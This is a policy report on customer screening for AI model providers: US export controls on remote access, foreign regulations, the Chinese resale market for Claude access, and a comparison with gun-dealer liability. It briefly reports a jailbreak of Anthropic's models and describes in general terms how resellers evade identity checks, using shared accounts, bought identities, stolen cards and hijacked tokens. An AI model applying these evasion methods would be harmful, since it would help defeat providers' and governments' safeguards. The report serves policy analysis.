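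The Department of Commerce's proposal would not have covered people who use a finished model. It defined a customer as anyone who contracts with a cloud company to create or maintain an account. If a start-up rented servers to run a chatbot with a million users, only the start-up would have counted as a customer, because the users would have no contract with the cloud company.

Cloud companies and web hosts had until the end of April 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. i2Coalition, a trade group for cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, points out in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. A duty drafted with Amazon and Microsoft in mind would have applied to them too. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule, and a proposed rule is not legally binding. When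 the Trump administration returned to the subject in November 2026, it used export licences for chips.

### Eighteen days of controls on two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to both models. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

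The reported reasons were about security. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had apparently found ways around the models' safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reports that one unnamed source told Semafor the government also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos 5.

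The directive did not require passport checks, as far as the reports show, but it applied a distinction between Americans and everyone else that only a passport check could establish. Anthropic had asked few users for documents by then, so it had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. Shutting the models down completely was the only safe way to comply.

Better records on its account holders would not have solved this. When a hospital or bank buys access, the provider can verify the institution, its registration number and the person who signs. But the institution's employees use the model, and some of them are foreign nationals. To obey a rule about nationality, the provider would need each employee's citizenship or would have to trust the employer to keep foreign employees from using the model. For customers who come through a cloud platform, it would have to trust the platform too.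 A rule based on who owns a company is much easier to apply, because the provider has to check ownership only once per customer.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The terms on which the government lifted them are unclear. Anthropic's announcement, as Xinhua quotes it, mentions no conditions. But ten days later, both The News International and Il Sole 24 Ore still reported that US policy restricted access to models including Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Their information may have been out of date, or some limit for Chinese companies may have remained.

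The directive also fit poorly with the government's older view of software. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the country. But BIS had long held that a company exports nothing when it keeps software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, so long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets out this history. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 received answers from models that stayed on the servers.

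### The November 2026 rule on data centres

On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule took effect that obliges companies to check who is behind a customer. It is an interim final rule, which means that it already binds while the agency collects comments. Its target is a workaround. A Chinese company that cannot import the most advanced American chips could rent them in a data centre in another country, and BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use for AI.)

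The rule requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) defines these as companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The bureau decides on each licence case by case.

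"Significant" has a number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is then

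12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This threshold measures computing capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's counted total arithmetic. A customer could therefore rent 700 such chips for three years without reaching the capacity threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

Suppose a data centre operator in Norway buys 2,000 chips like the H100 and plans to rent 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, and the supplier needs no licence under this part of the rule. If the operator also rents the same customer another 500 chips at a second site, and the two sites are networked to work as one system, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the supplier does need a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count the sites together, and whether to keep the chips that serve Chinese customers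 separate.

Anthropic's ownership test is whether companies in unsupported regions own more than half of a customer, while BIS's is where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters. The two tests usually give the same result for a subsidiary, but they can give different results for a joint venture or for a company whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore. BIS also expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This standard of care leaves companies to work out which documents are enough.

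Much depends on what a seller "knows", which US export rules define broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from evidence that someone deliberately avoided the facts. A chip exporter that asks no questions about a data centre's tenants may therefore still be liable. This partly fixes the weakness of a pure knowledge standard, which lets sellers avoid liability by staying ignorant.

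If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing such services when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, saying they do not pose the same threat to national security.

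The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

None of this requires a model provider to identify the people who use its model. The rule covers chips, and BIS describes its concern as computing power in foreign data centres. An ordinary user who sends requests to Claude or GPT uses only a little computing power for a few seconds at a time. The rule might apply to a very large customer, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly, and BIS mentions running models as well as training them. An example would be a Chinese-owned customer whose requests alone kept the equivalent of 760 H100s busy in a data centre abroad.

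The rule also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed the export classification for AI model parameters, the only existing export category written for the models themselves. That classification would have restricted sending a model file abroad, but it would not have covered use through an API either.

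Each company and each rule uses its own test, so the same customer can get different answers. The table uses Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as an example.

| Policy or rule | What it turns on | Result for the subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Majority ownership from an unsupported region | Refused |
| OpenAI's policy | Country of use, and whether OpenAI can monitor for misuse | Served, though OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users in June 2026 |
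| Google's terms | Country of use, and no distillation | Served |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Alleged military links of the parent | No bar on buying model access |
| June 2026 directive | Nationality of each user | Foreign staff barred from two models until 30 June |
| November 2026 rule | Headquarters of the ultimate parent, and computing power above the threshold | May buy model access; a foreign data centre needs licensed chips to rent it more than about 760 H100s |

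### Other US law, in force and proposed

US sanctions law already applies to model providers. It makes American companies strictly liable for dealing with a sanctioned person, which gives providers a reason to check customers' names against the official lists. But the law does not prescribe how to check, and a customer can avoid a match by giving a false name. It also covers only sanctioned people, companies and territories, a small part of the group that a KYC duty would address.

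State law has so far focused on other duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not require them to identify users.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is the bill in Congress that bears most directly on remote access. It would extend the Commerce Department's export powers to cases where a foreigner uses a controlled item over a network, giving rules like the November one a firmer legal basis. But the bill would not itself tell cloud companies or model providers which customers to screen or what to ask them.

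### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act directly regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" those models pose, but the Act does not require them to identify their users. Providers may sign the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists possible safety measures, including limiting API access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually, but providers can choose other measures from the list. A signatory that offered a model with dangerous capabilities to anonymous customers would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The code therefore encourages customer checks for a few models but does not require them.

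The AI Act also requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, but it does not require those companies to give developers information about their customers. A developer would need that information to recognise a campaign spread across several resellers.

Age rules come closer to an identity check and affect many more people. Huxiu lists an EU requirement for age assurance on services that children are likely to use, a British requirement for "highly effective" age checks with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue, and age-verification duties in more than 25 US states. The British requirement comes from the Online Safety Act and applies to services that carry pornography and certain other content harmful to children. A service can meet such rules without learning anyone's name, as OpenAI's arrangement with Persona shows. But the rules have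 given AI companies a reason to build or buy systems for checking documents, which makes a later identity duty easier to introduce. Neither Britain nor the EU places a general legal duty on model providers to establish who their users are.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers of services that generate text, images, audio or video to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card number. Providers may not let unverified users publish content through the service. A phone number is enough because Chinese operators register numbers to real people. The April 2023 draft of China's separate measures on generative AI repeated this identity requirement. The final text, which took effect that August, omitted it, but the deep synthesis rules and the real-name provisions of the Cybersecurity Law stayed in force.

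The Chinese duty consists almost entirely of identity verification. It helps the authorities control what people publish and trace users afterwards. Unlike banks, providers do not have to ask what a business customer wants the model for or who ultimately owns the business. The duty covers only services offered inside China, so it probably does not cover a customer in Seoul or Berlin who uses a Chinese provider's API. It certainly does not cover anyone who downloads a Chinese model's parameters and runs the model on their own hardware.

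## What happened when AI companies shut out customers in China?

Many customers in China kept using the models through unauthorised resellers, often for far less than the official price. Nobody has counted those who gave up or switched to a Chinese model, so the overall effect of the ban is unknown.

Shutting out customers in China is still the closest thing to a direct test of customer screening for AI, especially at Anthropic, which backs its ban with phone and card requirements, an ownership rule and identity checks. It is a hard test, though, because the people shut out include professors, students and ordinary programmers, who want the models for the same reasons as everyone else, and because the Chinese government has little interest in enforcing an American company's terms. A rule that barred only a few thousand criminals would give resellers far fewer customers.

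### How the resale trade works

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes a supply chain with three layers. Account suppliers at the top register or buy accounts in bulk. Other specialists sell them what they need to pass a provider's checks, such as foreign phone numbers and recruited straw buyers. Transfer stations in the middle pool the accounts and take payment in yuan over WeChat or Alipay. The customers are individual programmers, companies, application builders and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Qian draws on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her account is more reliable on how the trade is organised than on how big it is.

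Hardly any operator runs the whole supply chain, so suspending one achieves little. If Anthropic closes a transfer station's accounts, the operator buys more. If the operator gives up, suppliers still have accounts to sell and customers still want Claude, and according to Qian a replacement can be running within hours. Customers can also shop around easily. Extracts from Matt Lenhard's investigation, in skybrian-links' *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, mention price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a directory that raffles off access keys daily.

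Governments and providers would struggle to find a link in this chain that they could cut. Most transfer stations run on free software that people have already copied thousands of times. A security company found the servers on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them. Accounts are probably the scarcest input, since providers keep closing them, and they are also what customer checks act on.

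### How much access is resold

Two counts of these relay servers come from Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their total later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). Markovic does not say how many of the 80,000 were working at the same time, so the difference between the counts is not evidence that the market grew eightfold.

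A server also isn't necessarily a separate business. One operator can run hundreds, and Qian reports that some programmers set up their own to keep their prompts private.

Team Cymru also examined traffic through one cluster of 304 relays on US servers. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, about 13 per relay, and uploaded some 14 terabytes over eight days in late August. Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic's API, and they uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts. Ordinary programming with a coding agent would produce a similar pattern, because the agent resends much of the code and conversation with every request and often gets back only a few lines. A company distilling the model would want long answers, so the lopsided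 traffic is weak evidence of distillation.

The ten busiest relays Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million website visits a month. That shows healthy demand, but visits can't be converted into a number of users, because one customer may visit daily while another's software uses the service without opening the website.

For *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is pegged to an ordinary currency. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in finding it in this market. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after US companies released new models. Chainalysis says it can't confirm the cause, and hobbyists are as keen to try a new model as distillers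 are.

Only one of these studies, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports what share of a group used unofficial services. It examined papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 (23 percent) used at least one unofficial service. The team then searched for other code that called the same services and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, most of them from institutions in China and other places with restricted access. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down before the team finished writing. Researchers who publish their code are an unusual group, and these papers predate Anthropic's identity checks. Still, people with no obvious wish to break rules evidently used unofficial services routinely.

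### Why is resold access so cheap?

Qian reports that resellers offer discounts of 70 to 90 percent, usually charging one yuan (about 14 cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens. An effective barrier should make access more expensive than buying from the provider, because a reseller who pays the official price must also cover the cost of phone numbers, cards and replacement accounts.

Lenhard found an even lower price, 425 yuan for $3,333 of Anthropic credit. His article converts this to about $0.13 per dollar, but the unit is wrong:

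425 yuan ÷ 3,333 ≈ 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 US cents.

That is a discount of about 98 percent, but it is based on one operator's advertised price, and the buyer may not have received what the operator promised.

The simplest explanation is that resellers don't pay the official API price. Anthropic sells a Max subscription for a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user gets far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. A transfer station can split one subscription among several customers and charge each by usage. As an invented example, suppose a fully used subscription provides $3,000 worth of API usage, spread evenly over 30 days. The reseller's cost for each dollar of usage then depends on how long the account survives. The last column adds $30 for a recruited person's identity, which is roughly the price Qian reports for another black market, where iris scans for the Worldcoin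 project sold for less than $30 each.

| Time until the provider closes the account | Cost per dollar of usage | Cost with a bought identity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 cents | 8 cents |
| 10 days | 20 cents | 23 cents |
| 3 days | 67 cents | 77 cents |

On these assumptions, shared subscriptions alone could support a discount of 70 to 90 percent, as long as accounts last for weeks. The identity check adds little to the seller's cost, but that cost rises tenfold if the provider catches the account after three days instead of thirty. The check would matter more if the provider could stop the same person from verifying again, because sellers would then need a new recruit for every closed account and might run out of recruits.

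A universal identity check would probably work well against one source of supply, free sign-up credits. Qian says that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 credit. At a tenth of the official price, that credit sells for 50 cents, so the business works only if an account costs less than that to create. Having to buy a $30 identity for each account would make this unprofitable.

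Some free access barely requires an account. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API that other software can use. Developers created 93 percent of these projects in 2026. The study counted projects rather than sales, so it doesn't show how much of the resale market free access supplies. But just over half of the projects used at least one of four chatbots, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Nobody in China needs to evade an American ban to use those two, which suggests that people repackage free access because it is free.

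Stolen cards and accounts are cheaper still. Qian notes that an account opened with a stolen card costs the operator almost nothing, and that nobody knows what share of the supply comes this way. Other operators pay with a real card and then reverse the charge. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack existing AI accounts and resell them. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. Gizmodo reports that Okta's researchers found 44,791 login tokens in one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. These tokens can let a thief into an account without a password. An identity check at sign-up does not prevent hijacking, because the real owner has already passed it.

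Qian also describes a trade in logs. A transfer station can record every prompt and answer, and records of a coding agent at work would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told her that selling access merely attracts customers and that the profit comes from the logs. This explanation is the least certain, because Qian could not verify that transfer stations systematically sell their logs, or to whom, although collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear origin.

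### Paying for one model and getting another

The remaining explanation is that some of the bargains are fake. A customer who pays for an expensive model may be getting a cheap one, and can't easily tell from the answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by buying access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through three of their 17 services. (Qian writes that they audited all 17.) For each of the 24 combinations of service and model, they compared the answers to a fixed set of questions with the known fingerprints of many models. Eleven of the 24, or 46 percent, matched a different model from the one advertised. When the researchers tried the method on servers they controlled, it wrongly flagged a server running the advertised model 3 percent of the time, so chance would account for about one of the eleven.

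Two of the services sold GPT-5 but apparently delivered a small open-weight model, which would save a lot of money. In four of the eleven cases, however, the mismatch doesn't look like cost-cutting, because the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. Careless routing or errors in the method may explain those cases.

The audit's best-known result is also hard to interpret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37 percent through the three unofficial services. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping. Yet in the fingerprint test all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one was an unusually poor match. Buyers got much less accurate answers, possibly because the services changed the model's settings or sent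 only some requests to a cheaper model.

The audit included no Claude models, which are at the centre of the Chinese trade. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in a comparison of 20 resale services with the official APIs. Seven of the 10 cheap services gave suspiciously different answers for at least one model, against 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would turn up about 7 times in 100 if price made no difference. When the team retested 35 pairs of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. The services had English websites and took cards or PayPal, so a transfer station that sells to Chinese customers over WeChat could be better or worse.

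Wu and colleagues found another way a low price can mislead. For the same request, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The team could confirm that customers paid for the surplus at one of the five. If a service charged a fifth of the official rate but added 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token request, the customer would pay slightly more than the official price for the original 1,000. The same surplus would hardly matter for a very long request.

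Shared subscriptions probably explain a good part of the ordinary discounts, and substitution and inflated bills make some prices look lower than they are. But an offer at 2 percent of the official price almost certainly means that the seller got the credit for next to nothing, or that the buyer doesn't get what was advertised.

None of these methods depends on China being shut out. Half of the services that Wu and colleagues tested sold below the official price to a customer in the United States. The low price in China is therefore poor evidence that the ban has no effect. A fairer test, which none of these studies makes, would compare the price of resold access in China with the price of the same quality of resold access in a country that Anthropic serves. If Chinese buyers pay more, the difference is what the ban adds to the price.

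The ban also creates risks that the price doesn't reflect. Okta lists sudden cut-offs when a provider closes accounts, and the operator's ability to see every prompt. These risks may not matter to a student but should matter a great deal to a bank or a weapons laboratory, so the ban may deter customers with secrets to protect more than it deters hobbyists. Many customers with secrets could instead run an open-weight model on their own machines.

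### The customers nobody counted

The measurements so far cover only people who got through. Judging the ban also requires knowing what happened to the rest. Suppose 1,000 programmers in China want to use Claude, and 300 of them buy from a transfer station. If the other 700 gave up, the ban stopped most of its targets. If 600 of them use a VPN, a service that makes their connection appear to come from another country, the ban stopped only 100. The count of relays would be the same in both cases. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she used a VPN to reach Claude from mainland China and did not trigger an identity check.

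The ban's effect is especially hard to judge for people who moved to a Chinese model. Some may have switched because of the ban, while others may have switched because Chinese models had become good and cheap enough to win them over anyway.

Anthropic could help clarify this by comparing traffic and new accounts before and after its ownership rule and identity checks took effect. But even its data would be hard to interpret, because a user who connects through a transfer station appears to be wherever the server is. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suspects that hidden Chinese users are part of the reason, though Singapore also has many technology companies.

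### Could prosecutors shrink the trade?

Qian concludes that blocking access rarely stops determined users, and that it creates a profitable business for anyone who can get them in. Lenhard expects identity checks to have much the same effect, saying the abuse "will just move somewhere else". Uren also thinks the trade is so profitable that it would adjust to anything short of an outright ban on the models.

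Feldman (2026) and two colleagues take a different view in the Lawfare article *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, contending that the US government already has the tools to go after people who resell access to American models. Such sellers advertise openly, and the article begins in an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days reselling access to Claude and ChatGPT. The two views are partly compatible, since a ban can create intermediaries and the government can then make their business riskier.

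For most models, the bar on Chinese customers comes from the companies' own terms, although Chainalysis describes the sellers as evading US export controls. The Commerce Department has long held that letting a foreigner use software on a US server is not an export, and breaking a company's terms is not normally a crime in itself. Prosecutors would have a stronger case based on the sellers' forged documents, stolen cards, and lies told to open accounts. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a deal can be wire fraud even when the liar does not intend the other side to lose money. That could cover a reseller who pays Anthropic's bills in full. The government would still have to prove that the lie mattered to the deal and that the reseller was after money or property.

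In the closest precedent, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced American AI technology to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The case shows that the government is willing to pursue middlemen, but it rests on export controls, which clearly apply to the servers. Prosecutors could not simply bring the same charge against someone who resells Claude.

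The tenants in Haidian can probably ignore an American indictment if they don't travel, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Qian notes that transfer stations also break Chinese rules on registering AI services, and that larger ones run a greater risk, but most operate without punishment. Account suppliers, recruiters and payment handlers in other countries are more exposed. The American government can also act against a foreign operation by seizing its servers. Uren reports that the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure belonging to the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate involved in scam compounds. But no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of the relays in Team Cymru's first count, so shutting down even half of the relays would have required action at five companies or more, and the operators could have rented new servers elsewhere.

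Uren sees more promise in acting against large companies that use the trade, such as Alibaba, which is listed in New York. But such action is politically difficult. In June 2026 the administration had a list of more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, ready for a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Such penalties might discourage companies from distilling Claude, but they would not deter small individual buyers, such as a student who buys ten yuan's worth of tokens.

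Prosecuting account suppliers would more directly target the supply of replacement accounts that keeps resold access cheap. A transfer station can keep operating after losing accounts because it can replace them quickly, but arresting a large supplier could make replacements scarce for a while. If that worked, prices on the price-comparison sites should rise, since sellers who paid more for accounts would soon have to charge more for tokens.

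## Does holding gun dealers responsible keep guns from criminals?

In several American cities, fewer newly sold guns reached criminals after police, journalists or lawyers pressured the shops that had been selling them. Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, and it does not establish that fewer criminals were armed afterwards. But the comparison is relevant to AI providers because gun shops have dealt for decades with customers who have genuine papers but are buying for someone else, and an AI provider's identity check doesn't catch such customers either. Gun shops are also an obvious place to intervene, since Becker and Marifian (2023) point out that licensed dealers made the first sale of most guns now in circulation.

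### What a dealer must do at a sale

Anyone in the business of selling guns in the United States needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). At each sale, the dealer checks the buyer's photo ID and has the buyer fill in a federal form. The buyer must state whether they belong to a barred group, such as people with felony convictions, and whether they are the actual buyer of the gun. A straw buyer has to lie about being the actual buyer, and that lie is a crime.

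The dealer then contacts the FBI's background check system, directly or through a state agency. If the dealer gets no final answer within three business days, federal law usually lets the sale go ahead, though buyers under 21 may have to wait longer. The check covers only the person at the counter, so a straw buyer with a clean record passes.

The rest depends on the dealer's judgement. Dealers may not sell to anyone they know, or have "reasonable cause to believe", is barred from having a gun. They also break the law if they knowingly help a straw buyer lie on the form. *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH* (2025) lists common signs of a straw purchase, including several handguns bought at once, near-identical guns, mistakes on the form, cash payment and odd behaviour by a companion in the shop.

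Dealers must also log every gun that comes in or goes out, keep the forms, and report anyone who buys two or more handguns within a span of five business days. If police later recover a gun, ATF can use its serial number to find the dealer, whose form names the first buyer. A dealer that receives a trace request therefore learns that one of its guns has turned up in an investigation.

Court papers from Philadelphia give a rough idea of how many straw buyers an attentive clerk could catch. The city sued three local gun shops in 2023 and hired Webster, a public health professor at Johns Hopkins University, as an expert witness. Prosecutors had charged at least 27 straw buyers over purchases at two of the shops, Delia's and Tanner's. A former ATF agent, also working for the city, reviewed the paperwork and identified the customers whose purchases staff should have stopped.

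| Shop | Straw buyers charged | Of these, with obvious signs | Guns they bought | Guns bought by those with obvious signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delia's | 19 | 8 | 49 | 33 |
| Tanner's | 8 | 3 | 65 | 45 |
| Both | 27 | 11 | 114 | 78 |

By this count, alert staff would have turned away 41 percent of the straw buyers but blocked the sale of 68 percent of the guns, because people who buy in bulk are easier to notice. The true figures are probably lower. The agent already knew that prosecutors had charged all 27, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they do to a busy clerk, and straw buyers whom prosecutors never noticed were probably more discreet.

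### How the law can punish a dealer

ATF can normally inspect a dealer once a year without a warrant and can revoke the licence for wilful violations, but it seldom does either. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that ATF inspects only 12 to 40 percent of dealers in a five-year period, and most dealers that break the rules keep their licences. The Biden administration told ATF in 2021 to revoke licences after a single serious violation, and the Trump administration ended that policy in April 2025.

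A milder penalty may change little. ATF inspectors concluded in 2016 that Delia's had knowingly made a straw sale, and the agency fined the shop and temporarily suspended its licence. Webster found no sign that Delia's had substantially changed its practices afterwards. The shop still had no written policy on straw purchases and no list of people to refuse.

Criminal cases against dealers are hard to win because prosecutors usually have to prove what the dealer knew. Many record-keeping offences are also only misdemeanours. In a civil suit, proving that the dealer was careless may be enough. Dozens of cities brought such suits around 2000, many of them against manufacturers as well. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over harm that criminals do with their products.

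The Act's text, published by GovInfo, contains several exceptions, including one for negligent entrustment, or handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. According to *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, Everytown Law's guide for lawyers who bring such suits, the claimant must show that the seller knew or should have known that the recipient was likely to use the gun in a way that created an unreasonable risk of injury. When the recipient is a straw buyer, the claimant can argue that passing the gun on is itself a dangerous use. For a company's other conduct, another exception requires knowledge rather than negligence. It allows suits against makers and sellers that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns and so cause the harm.

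### What juries and the Supreme Court decided

The best-known verdict under these exceptions concerned Badger Guns, a shop near Milwaukee. In 2009 Julius Burton, who was too young to buy a handgun, paid Jacob Collins $40 to buy one for him there. A month later Burton shot two police officers in the face. The officers sued, and in October 2015 a jury found the shop negligent. They had argued in their lawsuit that several warning signs should have stopped the clerk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wisconsin gun shop is ordered to pay millions to injured police officers* (2015). The lesson for other retailers, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Badger Guns Case Highlights Retailers’ Legal Risk and Need for Compliance* (2015), is that a shop is responsible for its clerk's carelessness even if the owner never met the buyer.

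The jury awarded nearly $6 million, but the shop settled for $1 million two months later. The two officers received about $290,000 between them, and the rest went to the city, lawyers and other costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Gun Shop to Pay Officers $1M in Lawsuit Settlement* (2015). The case was only the second of its kind to reach a jury in the ten years after PLCAA. The gun shop won the first, in Alaska.

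A larger award in Baltimore shrank even more. In August 2025 a jury ordered the dealer Hanover Armory to pay $62 million for flooding the city with "ghost guns", untraceable weapons without serial numbers, according to the City of Baltimore's *Largest Ever Verdict Dealt Against Gun Dealer* (2025). The dealer appealed, and the city then settled for $2 million and strict limits on what the shop may sell, according to the Miami Herald's *Baltimore settles ghost gun lawsuit with Hanover Armory*. A jury's award is therefore a poor guide to what a careless seller ends up paying, although the limits on sales may matter more to the public than the money.

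Manufacturers are much harder to sue than dealers. Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, arguing that they had aided dealers' unlawful sales to traffickers by continuing to supply guns while knowing where some of them went. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in June 2025. The Court said that to aid a crime, a company has to take part in it and want it to succeed. Knowing that some dealers break the law is not enough, and neither is failing to supervise them. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

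The result might have been different if Mexico had identified particular unlawful sales and shown that a gun maker deliberately helped with them. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the makers can still face other suits. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, which is friendlier to the industry, also concludes that the Court left many questions open.

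Ten states have got round part of the shield by writing standards of responsible conduct for the gun industry, according to Giffords, a gun-control organisation. A company that knowingly breaks these standards falls under the exception for knowing violations. A discussion draft released in June by the Office of Senator Curtis (2026) would limit that exception to certain federal gun and export laws and equivalent state statutes. Courts would then have to decide whether a state's conduct standards count as equivalent.

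### Do a few shops supply most crime guns?

The usual argument for concentrating on dealers is that a small share of them sell most of the guns that police later trace. A 1998 ATF study found that 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for more than 57 percent of traced crime guns. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that 10 percent of dealers accounted for 95 percent of traced crime guns.

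Most of this concentration may reflect the fact that some dealers sell far more guns than others. If one shop sells 10,000 guns and another sells 100, and 1 percent of each shop's guns end up in crime, police will trace 100 guns to the first shop and one to the second, though both were equally careful. The campaign site Smoking Gun's *Gun dealers made at least $695 million from trafficked firearms* reports that 15 percent of dealers make 90 percent of retail sales. When the California researchers adjusted for sales volume, some dealers still sold more than their share of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker.

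Some differences between dealers remain after the adjustment, and a dealer or regulator could act on them. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed handguns sold in California between 1996 and 2021. A gun was more likely to turn up in crime if the dealer had a history of denied sales, if pawned guns made up more of its business, or if more of its recent sales had already become crime guns. A high rate of denials shows that the background check is working, but it may also show that barred buyers regard the shop as a good place to try. In a small Baltimore survey cited by Webster, nearly a third of respondents active in the underground gun market said that some local shops had staff who would sell off the books or let a straw purchase through.

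Delia's stands out even among busy shops. In 2020 police in Pennsylvania recovered 1,646 guns less than a year after their sale, a common sign of a straw purchase, and Delia's had sold 130 of them, or 7.9 percent. About half of such guns turn up in Philadelphia, so Webster doubles the figure and estimates that Delia's supplied 15.8 percent of the city's total. He calls this estimate conservative, but it is the upper limit because it assumes that police recovered all 130 guns inside the city. The raw count also doesn't account for Delia's total gun sales.

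Another weakness of trace data is that police do not trace a random sample of crime guns. According to Smoking Gun, only 55 percent of police agencies trace guns at all. A dealer near a city that traces every crime gun will therefore look worse than an identical dealer near a city that doesn't. This bias matters less in studies that follow one city over time, as long as its police do not change their tracing habits when the pressure on dealers begins.

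### Milwaukee, before and after

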